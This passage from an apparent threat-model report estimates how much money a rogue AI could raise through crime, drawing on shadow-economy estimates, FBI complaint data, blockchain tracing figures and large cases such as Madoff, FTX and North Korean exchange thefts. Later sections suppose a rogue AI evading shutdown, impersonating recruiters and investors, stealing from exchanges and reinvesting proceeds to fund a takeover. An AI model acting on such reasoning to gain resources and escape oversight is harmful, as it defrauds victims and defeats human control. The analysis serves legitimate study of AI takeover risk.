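Schneider (2010), in *Turnover of organized crime and money laundering*, used the MIMIC model to estimate criminal revenue directly. The causes in his model included drug dealing, illegal arms sales, human trafficking and the quality of the legal system, and the indicators were confiscated money, prosecutions and cash per person. He estimated that the turnover of organised crime in 20 wealthy countries rose from $270 billion in 1995 to $614 billion in 2006, but described the results as very rough and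 preliminary.

The level came from John Walker's estimates, so we cannot use the model to check them. The growth is also doubtful, because confiscations and prosecutions rise when police work harder or legislators pass stricter laws, even if criminals earn no more. Schneider also expected more organised crime to mean more cash, but Quirk had found that this relationship had reversed by the early 1990s. Five of the eight causes were statistically significant, which shows that they help explain the model's index but not that the index tracks criminal revenue. UNODC still included Schneider's model figures among the estimates it pooled.

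Schneider warns against combining crime and the shadow economy into a single total. Undeclared construction produces buildings, and he treats such work as a complement to official GDP, but burglary adds nothing to a country's output.

### How loose the limit is

A ceiling of $15 trillion on the income an AI system could get from crime is far too high in one respect and incomplete in another.

The shadow economy's size sets the limit too high because most of the money pays many people for ordinary work. In Uzbekistan, according to Asia-Plus' *One third of Uzbekistan's GDP comes from informal and shadow economy* (2025), unregistered households and traders produced about $16 billion in the first half of that year, and registered businesses concealed another $5 billion. Farming had the highest hidden share of any sector. EY finds that in most countries the share of workers in informal jobs is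 well above the shadow economy's share of GDP, which suggests that these workers typically produce and earn less than others. A computer program can't pick cotton or lay bricks, and the wages of people who do aren't held in a central account that it could take them from.

An AI could sell writing or software under a false name without declaring the income, and those sales would by definition be part of the shadow economy. But customers would pay online, so an estimate based on missing banknotes would probably not include them.

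The figure is incomplete because it measures production, and theft produces nothing. International accounting rules count illegal goods and services that people buy willingly, so heroin sales belong in GDP, even though the United States leaves them out. But if a hacker takes $10 million from a company's bank account, the money changes owner and neither GDP nor the shadow economy grows. The same is true of a ransom or the retired teacher's payment to the fake investment fund.

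Theft and fraud could in principle bring in more than the whole shadow economy, because criminals can take money that people earned legally, including savings from earlier years. Nobody has shown that these crimes bring in anywhere near $15 trillion a year.

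## What fraud, ransomware and cryptocurrency crime bring in

Estimates of hidden production leave out theft and fraud, but both can be partly measured from victims' reports to the police and from the public payment records that most cryptocurrencies keep. Totals from these records cover the crimes that a software system could commit most easily. They are far smaller than the figures for laundering or false invoices once payments that aren't criminal income are removed.

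### Losses reported to the FBI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) takes reports of online crime from the public. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), it received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion, 26 percent more than in 2024. The average loss per complaint was $20,699, but it varied greatly by type of crime.

| Crime | Complaints | Reported loss | Average per complaint |
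|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.6 billion | $118,500 |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.0 billion | $123,000 |
| Fake technical or customer support | 47,794 | $2.1 billion | $44,700 |
| Phishing and spoofing (messages that imitate a real company) | 191,561 | $216 million | $1,100 |
| Ransomware | 3,611 | $32 million | $9,000 |

Most of the investment fraud, $7.2 billion, involved cryptocurrency. A stranger starts a conversation by text message or on a dating site, then moves it to a private chat and recommends a fake trading platform. The platform displays invented profits to encourage larger deposits, and when the victim tries to withdraw money, the criminals demand taxes and fees. Most of the work is conversation, and criminal groups in Southeast Asia use victims of human trafficking to do it.

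Reported losses from investment fraud rose by 89 percent between 2023 and 2025, while those from business email compromise stayed near $3 billion. Some of the increase may have come from victims becoming more willing to report their losses.

These figures measure victims' losses, which can differ from what criminals received. In 2025 the FBI asked banks to freeze transfers in 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion, and the banks froze $679 million. That is about 3 percent of all reported losses, so freezing accounts for only a small difference between losses and criminals' receipts. Fake investment profits could create a larger difference, because a victim who deposited $50,000 and saw a balance of $200,000 may report the larger sum. FBI analysts adjust losses where they think it appropriate and remove duplicates as far as they can, but they depend on what victims tell them.

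The total is also mostly American. Complaints from abroad came from more than 200 countries but accounted for only about $1.6 billion.

### How analysts count cryptocurrency payments

A blockchain shows the amount of each payment and the addresses that sent and received it, but not the names of their owners. To make an on-chain estimate, an analyst first connects an address to a crime, using a victim's complaint, a court case or a sanctions list. The analyst then looks for other addresses with the same owner. For example, two addresses that supply coins for a single payment probably belong to the same owner. Finally, the analyst adds up the payments these addresses received from outside the group and converts the total to dollars.

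Suppose a victim reports an address that received $2 million in 2025. An analyst then finds that a second address has the same owner, and that it received $3 million in 2025 and $5 million in 2024. The estimate for 2025 rises from $2 million to $5 million, and the estimate for 2024 rises by $5 million, long after that year has ended.

Such revisions can be very large. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency for police forces and businesses, first estimated that illicit addresses had received $24.2 billion in 2023. A year later, its *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) raised that estimate to $46.1 billion, an increase of 90 percent. Chainalysis first estimated $40.9 billion for 2024, an apparent fall from 2023, but a year later it raised the estimate to $57.2 billion, which made 2024 an apparent rise.

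Comparing one year's first estimate with the revised estimate for the year before therefore tends to understate growth. But some revisions reflect changes in what counts as illicit. When a government puts an exchange on a sanctions list, payments to that exchange can enter the total even if its customers are doing what they did before.

### What the $154 billion contains

Chainalysis's first estimate of illicit cryptocurrency flows in 2025 was at least $154 billion. This is a lower bound because it covers only the wallets identified so far, according to Help Net Security's *Crypto crime hits record levels as state actors move billions* (2026). It is a poor lower bound for criminal revenue, however, because most of the money, about $104 billion, went to sanctioned entities, as AMBCrypto reports in *Sanctioned entities moved $104B through crypto in 2025*.

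Much of that was probably trade paid for in A7A5, a cryptocurrency pegged to the Russian rouble. A7A5 processed over $93.3 billion, according to crypto.news' *Illicit crypto flows hit $154B as sanctions drive record on-chain activity*. If a Russian importer uses A7A5 to pay $1 million for electronics, the payment may break sanctions law, but the importer has spent its own money and received goods. Only the fees intermediaries charge to arrange the payment resemble criminal income. If the tokens then pass through two more sanctioned companies, the same $1 million can add $3 million to the total.

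Payments to sanctioned entities also account for most of the growth in the Chainalysis total. Torpey's *Illicit Crypto Flows Climbed to $154 Billion in 2025* reports that these payments rose by 694 percent, which implies that they were about $13 billion in 2024. Excluding them, the total rose from about $44 billion to $50 billion, or 13 percent. This fits the company's claim, reported in The Defiant's *Crypto Crime Hits Record $154 Billion as Sanctioned States Turn to Blockchain*, that 2025 would have been a record year even without sanctioned activity.

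Chainalysis had identified $14 billion of the remaining $50 billion as payments to scams, and projected that this figure would reach $17 billion as it found more addresses. That leaves about $36 billion for thefts, ransomware, drug markets and other crime. Much of the upward revision for 2023 came from what Chainalysis calls illicit actor organisations. If these include businesses that serve other criminals, part of the $36 billion is payments between criminals rather than money from victims or customers.

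Chainalysis's separate figure for laundering in 2025 is over $82 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). Adding it to the $154 billion would count some money twice.

### A similar total with different contents

TRM Labs, a competing tracing company, reached almost the same total. Its *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) puts illicit cryptocurrency payments in 2025 at $158 billion, up from $64.5 billion in 2024. The two companies agree much less about what makes up the total.

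| Category | Chainalysis | TRM Labs |
|---|---|---|
| All illicit payments | $154 billion | $158 billion |
| Sanctioned entities | $104 billion | $93 billion |
| Payments in A7A5 | $93.3 billion | $72 billion |
| Scams and fraud | $14 billion | $35 billion |
| Total without sanctioned entities | $50 billion | $65 billion |

The $21 billion difference over A7A5 is larger than Chainalysis's entire figure for scams. According to TRM, about 34 percent of trading in the token was probably wash trading, in which connected parties pass tokens back and forth to make a market look busy. If that share applied to all $72 billion, more than $24 billion of it would be wash trading.

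TRM says wallets belonging to the Russian payment network A7 received $39 billion in addition to the $72 billion in A7A5. But the two figures must overlap, because they add up to $111 billion and TRM's total for all sanctioned entities is $93 billion. Subtracting all sanctioned entities removes some real criminal revenue along with lawful trade, because the category includes the network around Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate whose chairman American prosecutors accuse of running scam compounds.

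The companies' estimates for scams also differ. TRM's $35 billion consists of $23 billion it considers verified and $12 billion paid to addresses named in complaints from the public. Even the verified part is well above Chainalysis's $14 billion. The companies may have found different addresses or classified the same ones differently, but outsiders can't easily tell which, because attributed addresses are a large part of what these companies sell.

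FBI complaints provide a rough check on these estimates. In 2025, people who filed complaints mentioning cryptocurrency, most of them Americans, reported losing $11.4 billion. That is about a third of TRM's figure for scams worldwide, but about four-fifths of Chainalysis's $14 billion, which is hard to believe when so many victims live elsewhere. Some of these complaints concern other crimes or overstate the loss, but the comparison suggests that Chainalysis's figure is too low.

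TRM's figure, by contrast, overstates what criminals keep, because frauds sometimes pay out part of the money they receive. Pyramid and Ponzi schemes, which pay earlier investors with later investors' money, received about $6.1 billion. If a scheme takes in $100 million and pays back $60 million to keep investors interested, the organisers keep at most $40 million, but the on-chain estimate is $100 million.

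Thefts from exchanges and other cryptocurrency services are easier to count because the owner usually notices at once. TRM puts the total at $2.87 billion, about half of it from one theft it attributes to North Korea. The thieves may have received less, since they have to sell the coins before anyone freezes them.

Ransomware brings in less. Akira, the highest-earning group in 2025, received $150 million, almost twice as much as the runner-up. TRM counted 161 active ransomware variants. If each had earned Akira's total divided by its own rank, together they would have earned about $850 million. The real distribution may be different, but a total of many billions is unlikely when the top group received $150 million.

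TRM leaves out crimes that begin with ordinary money. If a company wires $1 million to a fraudster's bank account and he uses it to buy bitcoin, the loss can appear in the FBI's total but not in TRM's. An estimate of all online crime therefore has to combine complaints with on-chain data and count the cryptocurrency frauds that appear in both only once.

### Surveys and a few large answers

Complaint data leave out victims who don't report their losses, so researchers also survey random samples of people about what they have lost. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, by Florêncio and Herley of Microsoft Research (2011), explains why the results can be badly wrong even when nearly everyone answers truthfully.

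A survey estimates the total loss by scaling up the answers:

*estimated loss = (population / respondents) × sum of reported losses*

With 1,000 respondents and a population of 200 million, each dollar that someone reports losing becomes $200,000 in the estimate. Suppose 20 respondents say they lost money. Nineteen report losing $500 each, which adds $1.9 billion to the estimate. The twentieth reports losing $50,000, which adds $10 billion. The estimate is $11.9 billion, and 84 percent of it comes from one person. If he lost $5,000 and someone typed an extra zero, the estimate should have been $2.9 billion.

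Something similar nearly happened in 2006, when the US Federal Trade Commission surveyed 4,917 people about identity theft and estimated losses of $15.6 billion after discarding two answers. Including those two, one of which claimed $999,999 for stolen intellectual property, would have added $37.3 billion. The Commission's estimates for 2004 and 2008 were $47 billion and $54 billion, so either losses fell by about two-thirds and recovered within four years, or the method was extremely unreliable.

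A few people really do suffer most of the losses, which makes the problem hard to avoid. Florêncio and Herley describe this with a Pareto distribution, a curve often used for wealth. The share of all losses that falls on the worst-affected fraction *P* of victims is:

*W = P^((α − 2)/(α − 1))*

Losses are more concentrated when *α* is closer to 2. American wealth has an *α* of about 2.32, which means the top 5 percent hold 48 percent of the total. If a crime affects 2 percent of people, a survey of 1,000 finds about 20 victims, and the top 5 percent is one person. If losses are distributed like wealth, nearly half the estimate should come from that person's answer, even if everyone tells the truth. Losses in an earlier set of IC3 complaints were even more concentrated, with an average of $5,580 and a median of $575.

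False survey answers push estimates upward because a reported loss can't be below zero but can be exaggerated without limit. People can also invent losses. If a crime affects 1 percent of people and another 1 percent falsely claim to be victims, up to half the reported cases could be false. Victims may also be more willing to take part. If they are five times as likely as other people to respond, a survey of a rare crime will overestimate the share of victims by a factor of about five.

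An honest survey can also greatly underestimate fraud losses. Suppose one person in 10,000 loses $500,000 to fraud. In a population of 200 million, those losses total $10 billion. A random survey of 1,000 people has about a 90 percent chance of including none of these victims, which would produce an estimate of zero. If the survey included one victim, the estimate would be $100 billion.

The Federal Reserve handles this problem in its wealth surveys by adding an extra sample of very rich households. Fraud researchers have no comparable way to find the people who lost most. Florêncio and Herley conclude that "no faith whatever can be placed" in cybercrime surveys. That may be too harsh on a survey that includes enough victims and checks the largest answers, but few estimates come with enough detail to show whether the researchers did both.

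Complaints and blockchain records don't have this particular fault, because nobody extrapolates from them to a whole population. A victim who exaggerates a loss by $50,000 adds $50,000 to the FBI's total, rather than $10 billion.

### The global fraud estimate

Nasdaq Verafin, whose model put all illicit financial activity at $4.4 trillion, estimates that fraud caused $579.4 billion of losses in 2025, 28 times the FBI's total. Its estimate is close to the $640 billion that UNODC's national fraud estimates imply today, but the model draws on UNODC's work, so the two figures are not independent.

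The FBI's figure is lower than the $579 billion estimate partly because it mainly covers one country. Americans reported losing about $19.3 billion, and the United States produces roughly a quarter of the world's output. If people everywhere reported losses in the same proportion to GDP, the world total would be about $77 billion. Actual losses would be $579 billion if victims reported only 13 percent of the money they lost.

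That is possible, but the two figures also cover different crimes. Fraud includes forged cheques and false claims made in person, and Nasdaq Verafin does not limit its estimate to online crime. Its figure is therefore not an estimate of what a software system could collect, though such a system could commit some of these frauds.

Estimates of cybercrime as a whole have been even less consistent. Florêncio and Herley found figures from a two-year period that ranged from $560 million to $1 trillion. The lower was a Cisco researcher's figure for losses, while the higher referred to criminal revenue and came from an AT&T executive's written testimony to a US Senate committee in 2009. Neither is a useful upper or lower limit for today's estimates.

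### How much goes unreported

Ransomware provides the clearest evidence of under-reporting. The Akira group alone received more than four times the $32 million that the FBI recorded for all ransomware in 2025. Akira has victims in many countries, but this can't explain the whole difference, because the FBI's figure covers every ransomware group. The FBI calls the figure artificially low because some victims file a complaint without stating a loss and others report directly to a local office.

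Nobody has such a good comparison for ordinary fraud. CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026) notes that an unknown number of victims never report the crime. TRM suggests many victims are embarrassed, doubt anyone can recover the money, or don't realise they have been cheated.

The share of victims who report a crime can differ greatly from the share of losses reported. If nine people lose $1,000 each and one loses $91,000, and only the last reports it, 10 percent of victims have reported 91 percent of the money. People with large losses probably have more reason to report them, so multiplying the FBI's total by ten because one victim in ten reports would overstate total losses.

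Adding figures from different sources can also exaggerate the total. AARP (2026), an organisation for older Americans, cites the FBI's investment fraud figure alongside $7.9 billion reported to the Federal Trade Commission. A victim can complain to both agencies, so adding the two figures could count the same loss twice. Adding FBI complaints about cryptocurrency to on-chain estimates of scams carries the same risk.

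Under-reporting seems to be the larger error in the complaint data. Counting unreported fraud could plausibly double or triple the FBI's total. Frozen transfers account for only about 3 percent of that total, and exaggerated losses would have to be very common to halve it. The larger error in the headline cryptocurrency totals is overstatement, because well over half of each consists of payments to sanctioned entities.

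### A range for online crime

A low estimate can start with four sums that mostly don't overlap and total about $36 billion. TRM counted $23 billion in verified fraud and $2.9 billion in thefts. Ransomware adds perhaps $0.85 billion, and losses reported to the FBI in complaints that didn't mention cryptocurrency add $9.5 billion.

This leaves out nearly all fraud paid in ordinary money by victims outside the United States. If they lose half as much relative to GDP as Americans report, that adds about $14 billion and brings the total to $50 billion. The total still excludes such fraud when American victims don't report it. But it also counts some Ponzi money that went back to investors, so $50 billion is a low estimate but not a strict minimum.

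A high estimate can start with the $77 billion obtained by extrapolating from American complaints to the whole world. If victims report a third of the money they lose, which is a guess, actual losses are about $230 billion. Rounding up to $250 billion allows for some thefts and ransoms that companies don't report to the FBI. If victims instead report half the money, losses before rounding are about $154 billion, and if they report a fifth, about $385 billion.

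| Figure for 2025 | What it counts | Likely error as a measure of yearly revenue from online crime |
|---|---|---|
| FBI, $20.9 billion | Losses in complaints, mostly from Americans | Too low, because many victims don't report and most live elsewhere |
| FBI, $32 million | Ransomware losses in complaints | Far too low, even for ransomware alone |
| Chainalysis, $154 billion | Payments to all identified illicit addresses | Unclear overall; includes sanctioned trade but misses frauds paid in ordinary money |
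| Chainalysis, $14 billion identified, $17 billion projected | Cryptocurrency payments to scams | Too low, even for cryptocurrency scams |
| TRM, $158 billion | Payments to identified illicit addresses, plus thefts | Unclear, for the same reasons as Chainalysis's total |
| TRM, $35 billion | Cryptocurrency payments to fraud, including $12 billion from public complaints | Too low for online crime, though Ponzi repayments inflate it |
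| TRM, $2.87 billion | Cryptocurrency stolen in hacks | Covers only one crime, and thieves may receive less |
| Nasdaq Verafin, $579.4 billion | Modelled fraud losses worldwide | Probably too high, because it isn't limited to online fraud |
| Combined estimate, $50 billion to $250 billion | Fraud, theft and extortion committed online | Depends mainly on how much fraud goes unreported |

The range for fraud, ransomware and cryptocurrency crime is 0.04 to 0.2 percent of world GDP. An operator that collected 1 percent of this money would take in $500 million to $2.5 billion a year before costs, compared with $10 billion to $64 billion for 1 percent of all laundered money.

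## The largest single frauds, thefts and embezzlements

A few people and groups have each taken billions of dollars through fraud, theft or embezzlement. The table covers nine large cases, using court records, official statements and news reports. The sums for Madoff, 1MDB, FTX, OneCoin and the Prince Group come mainly from American prosecutors and court officials, and those for Truong My Lan come from Vietnamese courts. Prosecutors accuse the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate, of running scam compounds, and it denies the allegations.

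| Case | Years | Headline sum | Money obtained | What ended it | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernard Madoff, New York fund manager | Early 1990s or before, to 2008 | $65 billion in customer balances | About $17.5 billion, net of withdrawals | A rush of withdrawals in the financial crisis | More than $14 billion |
| 1MDB, a Malaysian state fund; financier Jho Low and officials | 2009–2015 | $4.5 billion | $4.5 billion | Leaks to journalists | About $1.4 billion through American cases |
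| FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange; Sam Bankman-Fried | 2019–2022 | $11 billion | $8 billion from customers, $3 billion from investors and lenders | A run on the exchange | At least $14.7 billion, after asset prices rose |
| OneCoin, a fake cryptocurrency; Ruja Ignatova and Karl Greenwood | From 2014 | $4 billion | About €4 billion in sales by the end of 2016 | Police investigations; Ignatova vanished in 2017 | Little |
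| Truong My Lan, Saigon Commercial Bank | 2012–2022 | $44 billion in loans | $12.5 billion | Her arrest | Uncertain; depends on sales of seized property |
| Bangladesh Bank; North Korean hackers | 2016 | $951 million | $81 million | Bank staff stopped most payments | About $15 million |
| Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange; North Korean hackers | 2025 | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion, before conversion costs | Nothing; the theft succeeded | About 4 percent frozen after two months |
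| Prince Group; chairman Chen Zhi | Alleged, from about 2015 | $15 billion in bitcoin | Unknown | American charges in 2025, arrest in 2026 | American government holds the bitcoin |
| Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange; North Korean hackers | 2026 | $6.4 billion | At least $2.4 billion beyond freezing | Freezes, within an hour | $2.7 billion frozen, $28 million returned |

### What the headline sums contain

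Madoff told customers that he was trading shares for them, but he put their money in a bank account and paid withdrawals out of newer deposits. In November 2008 his customers' statements showed a total of about $65 billion, most of it invented profit. A customer who deposited $1 million and was told it grew 10 percent a year would have seen a balance of $4.2 million after 15 years, though Madoff had received only the original million. Customers who later filed claims had put in about $17.5 billion more than they had taken out.

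Most of the $17.5 billion lost in Madoff's fraud, the largest known Ponzi scheme, went to customers who withdrew more than they had deposited. One of them, the investor Jeffry Picower, gained $7.2 billion, which his estate later returned. Madoff and his wife listed assets of about $823 million at the end of 2008, but $700 million of this was the supposed value of his firm. The scheme therefore left him with little more than $100 million, apart from what he had already spent.

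Truong My Lan, a property developer, controlled more than 90 percent of Saigon Commercial Bank through shares held in other people's names. She had the bank lend to shell companies she controlled. The loans came to about $44 billion over a decade, but some only repaid earlier loans. The court found that she had embezzled $12.5 billion between 2018 and 2022, and put the total damage, including unpaid interest, at about $27 billion. Prosecutors said her driver had carried more than $4 billion in cash out of the bank. The $12.5 billion is probably the largest sum in the table that one person took and could spend freely.

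The Prince Group's headline figure of $15 billion depends mostly on the price of bitcoin. In October 2025 American prosecutors went to court to keep 127,271 bitcoin, then worth about that much, which they linked to Chen. Arkham, a company that traces cryptocurrency, found that in December 2020 almost the same number of coins, then worth about $3.5 billion, had left a mining business linked to him. Miners earn new bitcoin by running computers, and prosecutors say Chen paid for mining with money from scams, so the $15 billion is a poor measure of what the scams brought in. The indictment also cites an associate's boast in 2018 that they were earning $30 million a day. That would be $11 billion a year, about half of all losses reported to the FBI in 2025, but no published accounts exist to check it against.

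FTX's customers lost about $8 billion because Bankman-Fried let his own trading firm spend their deposits. Administrators later recovered more than the customers were owed on the day FTX collapsed, because some of his investments had risen in value. He had used about $500 million from the fraud to buy shares in the frontier AI developer Anthropic, and the administrators sold them for about $1.3 billion. He could buy them openly because everyone took him for a legitimate investor. The shares did not give him control of the company or use of its chips.

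### Attempts and results

In February 2016, hackers tried to steal $951 million from Bangladesh's central bank and got $81 million. After spending most of a year inside the bank's network, they sent 35 orders through SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use, telling the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to pay out money from Bangladesh's account. The New York Fed carried out five of them, worth $101 million. A bank handling one of these, for $20 million to Sri Lanka, stopped it because the hackers had misspelled "foundation". The other $81 million reached Manila, where most of it disappeared into casinos. The authorities recovered about $15 million.

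The thieves kept at most $66 million, or 7 percent of what they tried to take. Luck played a large part in limiting the loss. Staff in New York held up the remaining orders partly because the address of the Manila bank branch contained the word "Jupiter", also the name of a shipping company under sanctions.

The Binance thieves did better, but they also lost much of what they took. According to Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026), the money began leaving at about 4:20 p.m. Eastern Time on 29 October. Billions of dollars of it were in stablecoins, which their issuers can freeze, so the thieves hurried to exchange them for ether, which has no issuer. In nearly 20 minutes they exchanged $325 million of stablecoins for $285 million of ether, a loss of 12 percent. The issuers began freezing stablecoins at 5:14 p.m.

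Issuers and one blockchain's security council had frozen about $2.7 billion by the next day, and the thieves held about $2.4 billion in ether and bitcoin, according to TRM's account in Hindustan Times' *North Korea behind $6.3 billion Binance crypto theft*. That leaves about $1.3 billion of the $6.36 billion total unaccounted for. Hurried selling and the fall in prices after the news probably explain some of this. Some may be in thinly traded tokens, because Binance said about a tenth of what it had lost would take longer to replace, as reported in Prothom Alo's *FBI says North Korea behind USD 6b crypto theft from Binance* (2026).

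Stolen money can be frozen long before it is returned to its owner. The CBS News headline *FBI says it's recovered $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency stolen from Binance* overstates the recovery. The Justice Department had a court's permission to seize or restrain that sum, but a judge would normally still have to decide who owned it. Binance received its first repayment in December, which Jeong's *Binance claws back first slice of $6.3 billion it lost* puts at $27.8 million, less than half a percent of the loss. However, the thieves can't use frozen money even before it is returned to Binance.

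The thieves had not spent most of the rest either. Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) cites an estimate by the tracing company Elliptic that $2.35 billion was still in wallets linked to the theft in late November. They had mixed another $149 million in bitcoin with other people's coins.

How much a thief keeps depends heavily on the kind of asset. The Bybit hackers took mainly ether and related tokens, and two months later the exchange's chief executive said that about 4 percent was frozen. At Binance, 42 percent was frozen. Attackers can also lose money. In September 2025, attackers gained control of a $13 million account at Venus Protocol, a cryptocurrency lending service. Venus halted its system within 20 minutes and recovered everything within 12 hours, and its users then voted to freeze $3 million that the attackers still controlled, according to a Chainalysis analysis republished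 by Asia Times.

### North Korea

Most criminals in the table had one big success or ran one fraud that eventually collapsed. North Korea's hackers have stolen cryptocurrency every year since at least 2017, which makes them the closest known case to a persistent digital thief.

According to the same analysis in Asia Times, they stole at least $2.02 billion in 2025, 51 percent more than in 2024, bringing their total to at least $6.75 billion. TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, published the day after the Binance theft, puts the total since 2017 at about $12.8 billion, including $7.4 billion in 2026.

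TRM's figures imply a total of $5.4 billion up to the end of 2025, a fifth less than Chainalysis's $6.75 billion. The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report*, citing the researcher Taylor Monahan, also gives $6.75 billion, but across 263 incidents, while TRM counts only about 100 in a period of similar length. Two separate investigations would rarely match to the nearest $10 million, so one of the $6.75 billion figures may come from the other.

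Official estimates have been lower. South Korea's spy agency said in December 2022 that the hackers had stolen about $1.1 billion in five years, according to KJZZ's *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $6.3B hack on Binance* (2026). Chainalysis puts the total for 2022 alone at $1.65 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Хакери з КНДР викрали криптовалюту на $7,4 млрд у 2026 році*.

All these totals depend on analysts identifying the thief correctly. In *It's always North Korea*, White (2026) recalls describing North Korea as "very likely" responsible before the tracing companies had commented, because it is behind almost every cryptocurrency theft of this size. The FBI later named TraderTraitor, a North Korean group, although President Trump said he was not sure. TRM reached the same conclusion with high confidence, but noted that the thieves were laundering the money differently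 from those who robbed Bybit. The attribution is probably right, but if investigators come to expect North Korea behind every very large theft, they could blame it for a theft by someone who had copied its methods.

The hackers' income is very uneven. Five thefts account for $9.1 billion of TRM's total, and the other 95 or so averaged about $39 million each. In the first half of 2026 they took $643 million, down from about $1.7 billion a year earlier, and two attacks accounted for 90 percent of it, according to CoinGeek's *North Korean hackers stole two-thirds of crypto in 2026* (2026). The decline apparent in July was followed by a theft in September, for which Euronews' *North Korean hackers suspected in €332.8m crypto heist* (2026) names them as suspects, and by the Binance theft a month later.

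Even so, North Korea is good evidence that one operator can take a sizeable share of the money from online crime. The $2.02 billion it took in 2025 was between 0.8 and 4 percent of the estimated total for that year, $50 billion to $250 billion. The illustration of how crime could pay for a takeover used a 1 percent share of all criminal proceeds, a much larger pool, and nobody in the table has come close to that share.

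An AI system could do much of the hackers' work. Some get jobs at cryptocurrency companies under false names. Others pose as recruiters and ask applicants to complete a technical test, which steals passwords and code belonging to the applicants' current employers. They also pose as investors and ask executives about security during negotiations. All of this can happen by message or video call.

Thieves already use AI in some of these thefts. CBS News reports that American officials blame North Korea for FaceStealer, a scheme that used hijacked messaging accounts and deepfake video to steal $400 million in 18 months. Finance.ua says that the Binance thieves used AI to imitate the exchange's managers and persuade an employee to install malicious software. Binance first said that the hackers may have compromised an engineer's laptop, and later said that it had found other points of breach.

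An AI operator would lack the state backing that North Korea's hackers have. North Korea doesn't arrest them or hand them over to other countries, and it can support them through months of failure. The hackers also have long-standing contacts with Chinese-language laundering networks. A rogue AI would have to pay for its servers until a large theft succeeded. It couldn't be imprisoned, but this would be only a limited advantage over hackers in Pyongyang, whom other countries already can't arrest.

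Even with state protection, the hackers still face some limits on how fast they can steal. In the analysis republished by Asia Times, Chainalysis suggests that they carry out fewer attacks after a major theft and concentrate on laundering. If so, their yearly income depends partly on how much money the launderers can handle. An AI operator could run more copies of itself to break into more exchanges, but this would not help much if the stolen coins were already arriving faster than anyone would exchange them.

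Finance.ua compares the $7.4 billion stolen in 2026 with North Korea's 2023 GDP, which the United Nations estimated at $16.45 billion, a ratio of 45 percent. Excluding the $2.7 billion that issuers and others froze after the Binance theft lowers the ratio to 29 percent, and laundering costs would lower it further.

### Money that someone else had gathered

In most of these cases the money was already in one place. Truong My Lan controlled a bank that held other people's savings, and Bankman-Fried controlled an exchange that held customers' deposits. Malaysia's prime minister chaired the advisory board of 1MDB, a fund that had borrowed billions with the help of Goldman Sachs. The hackers controlled no institution, so they broke into ones that held large sums.

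Gaining people's trust took longer than gaining access to computer systems. Madoff had been chairman of the Nasdaq stock market, and he ran his fraud for at least 16 years. Truong My Lan needed a decade, hundreds of sham loan applications and a bribe of about $5 million to a bank inspector. The Bangladesh Bank hackers prepared for about a year, and most of the money stolen from Binance left in about 20 minutes. For an AI that people are trying to shut down, breaking in therefore seems more promising than building a reputation. But few institutions keep billions of dollars where a remote intruder can move them, and each large theft gives other institutions a reason to tighten their controls.

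An AI that a bank or exchange had already authorised to make payments would not have to break in. Its position would be closer to Truong My Lan's than to a hacker's, though presumably more people would be checking what it did.

OneCoin is the main exception among the proven cases, because its operators had to collect the money from the public. They sold packages of worthless coins to about 3.5 million people and paid buyers a commission for recruiting others. The company recorded sales of about €4 billion and profits of about €2.7 billion between late 2014 and late 2016. It is the nearest precedent for an AI that runs a very large number of small frauds, but not a close one, because many victims bought from friends and relatives or after seeing Ignatova speak in person. An AI would need to recruit people the same way or persuade strangers online.

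The yearly amounts vary less than the headline totals. Madoff's net takings were about $1 billion a year or less, and 1MDB's were $750 million. OneCoin took about $2 billion a year at its height, Truong My Lan about $2.7 billion from 2018, and FTX about $3 billion. North Korea averaged $1.4 billion a year from 2022 to 2025. All these figures are before costs, and Madoff paid most of the money back out to customers.

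### Whether the record is a ceiling

The table does not show that a single operator couldn't take much more than this, partly because it contains only cases that somebody discovered. A list compiled in 2007 would have left out Madoff, whose fraud was by then at least 15 years old. Thefts from exchanges are harder to miss, because customers soon want their money, but a patient embezzler inside a bank or a government could still be undetected.

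Corrupt rulers may have taken more than anyone in the table. Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation, reported in 2004 that Suharto, who ruled Indonesia for three decades, had embezzled an estimated $15 billion to $35 billion. No court tested the figure. Averaged over his rule, even the top of the range is a little over $1 billion a year, so including him raises the possible lifetime total much more than the yearly rate.

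In May, Gerut (2026), in *North Korean operatives stole $2 billion last year*, described the Bybit theft as the largest financial theft ever reported. Less than six months later, thieves took more than four times as much from Binance.

Such a jump is less surprising if large thefts follow a Pareto distribution, the curve that Florêncio and Herley used for losses to cybercrime. When a theft breaks the record, the chance that it is at least *k* times as large as the old record is then:

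*chance = k^(−(α − 1))*

Nobody has established *α* for thefts. If it were 2.32, the value for American wealth, 40 percent of new records would be at least double the old one, and about 14 percent would exceed it by at least the same factor as Binance exceeded Bybit. The curve has no upper limit, but an intruder can't take more than the target holds. A record of $6.4 billion is therefore weak evidence about whether a $15 billion theft is possible. The amount that exchanges keep in wallets connected to the internet would be better evidence.

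The same unevenness makes the record a poor guide to what a newcomer should expect. Chainalysis found that the largest theft of 2025 was more than 1,000 times the size of the median one, which implies a median below $1.5 million. An AI that attacked many targets would probably steal small amounts from most of them, and it might run out of money or get caught before it stole a large amount.

Human behaviour may also have kept the totals down. A thief with $50 million can retire, and Ignatova disappeared while OneCoin was still taking money. Others spend what they steal on houses, yachts and paintings, as 1MDB's thieves did. An AI that wanted nothing for itself could put everything into further crimes. This would raise its income only if spending more brought in more victims, and the table contains limited evidence of that. Madoff's scheme collapsed because he owed customers money that he didn't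 have, and spending less on himself would not have saved it. North Korea has been able to reinvest for almost a decade, but its results still depend on a few successful break-ins.

Past cases are more useful as a benchmark for forecasts than as an upper limit. A rogue AI that took $2 billion a year before costs would have precedents, though most of them involved control of an institution or the protection of a state. To take $10 billion a year, it would have to do better every year than North Korea did in 2026, when most of the money came from one theft and other parties froze more than two-fifths of the money stolen in it.

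## From criminal revenue to money that can be invested

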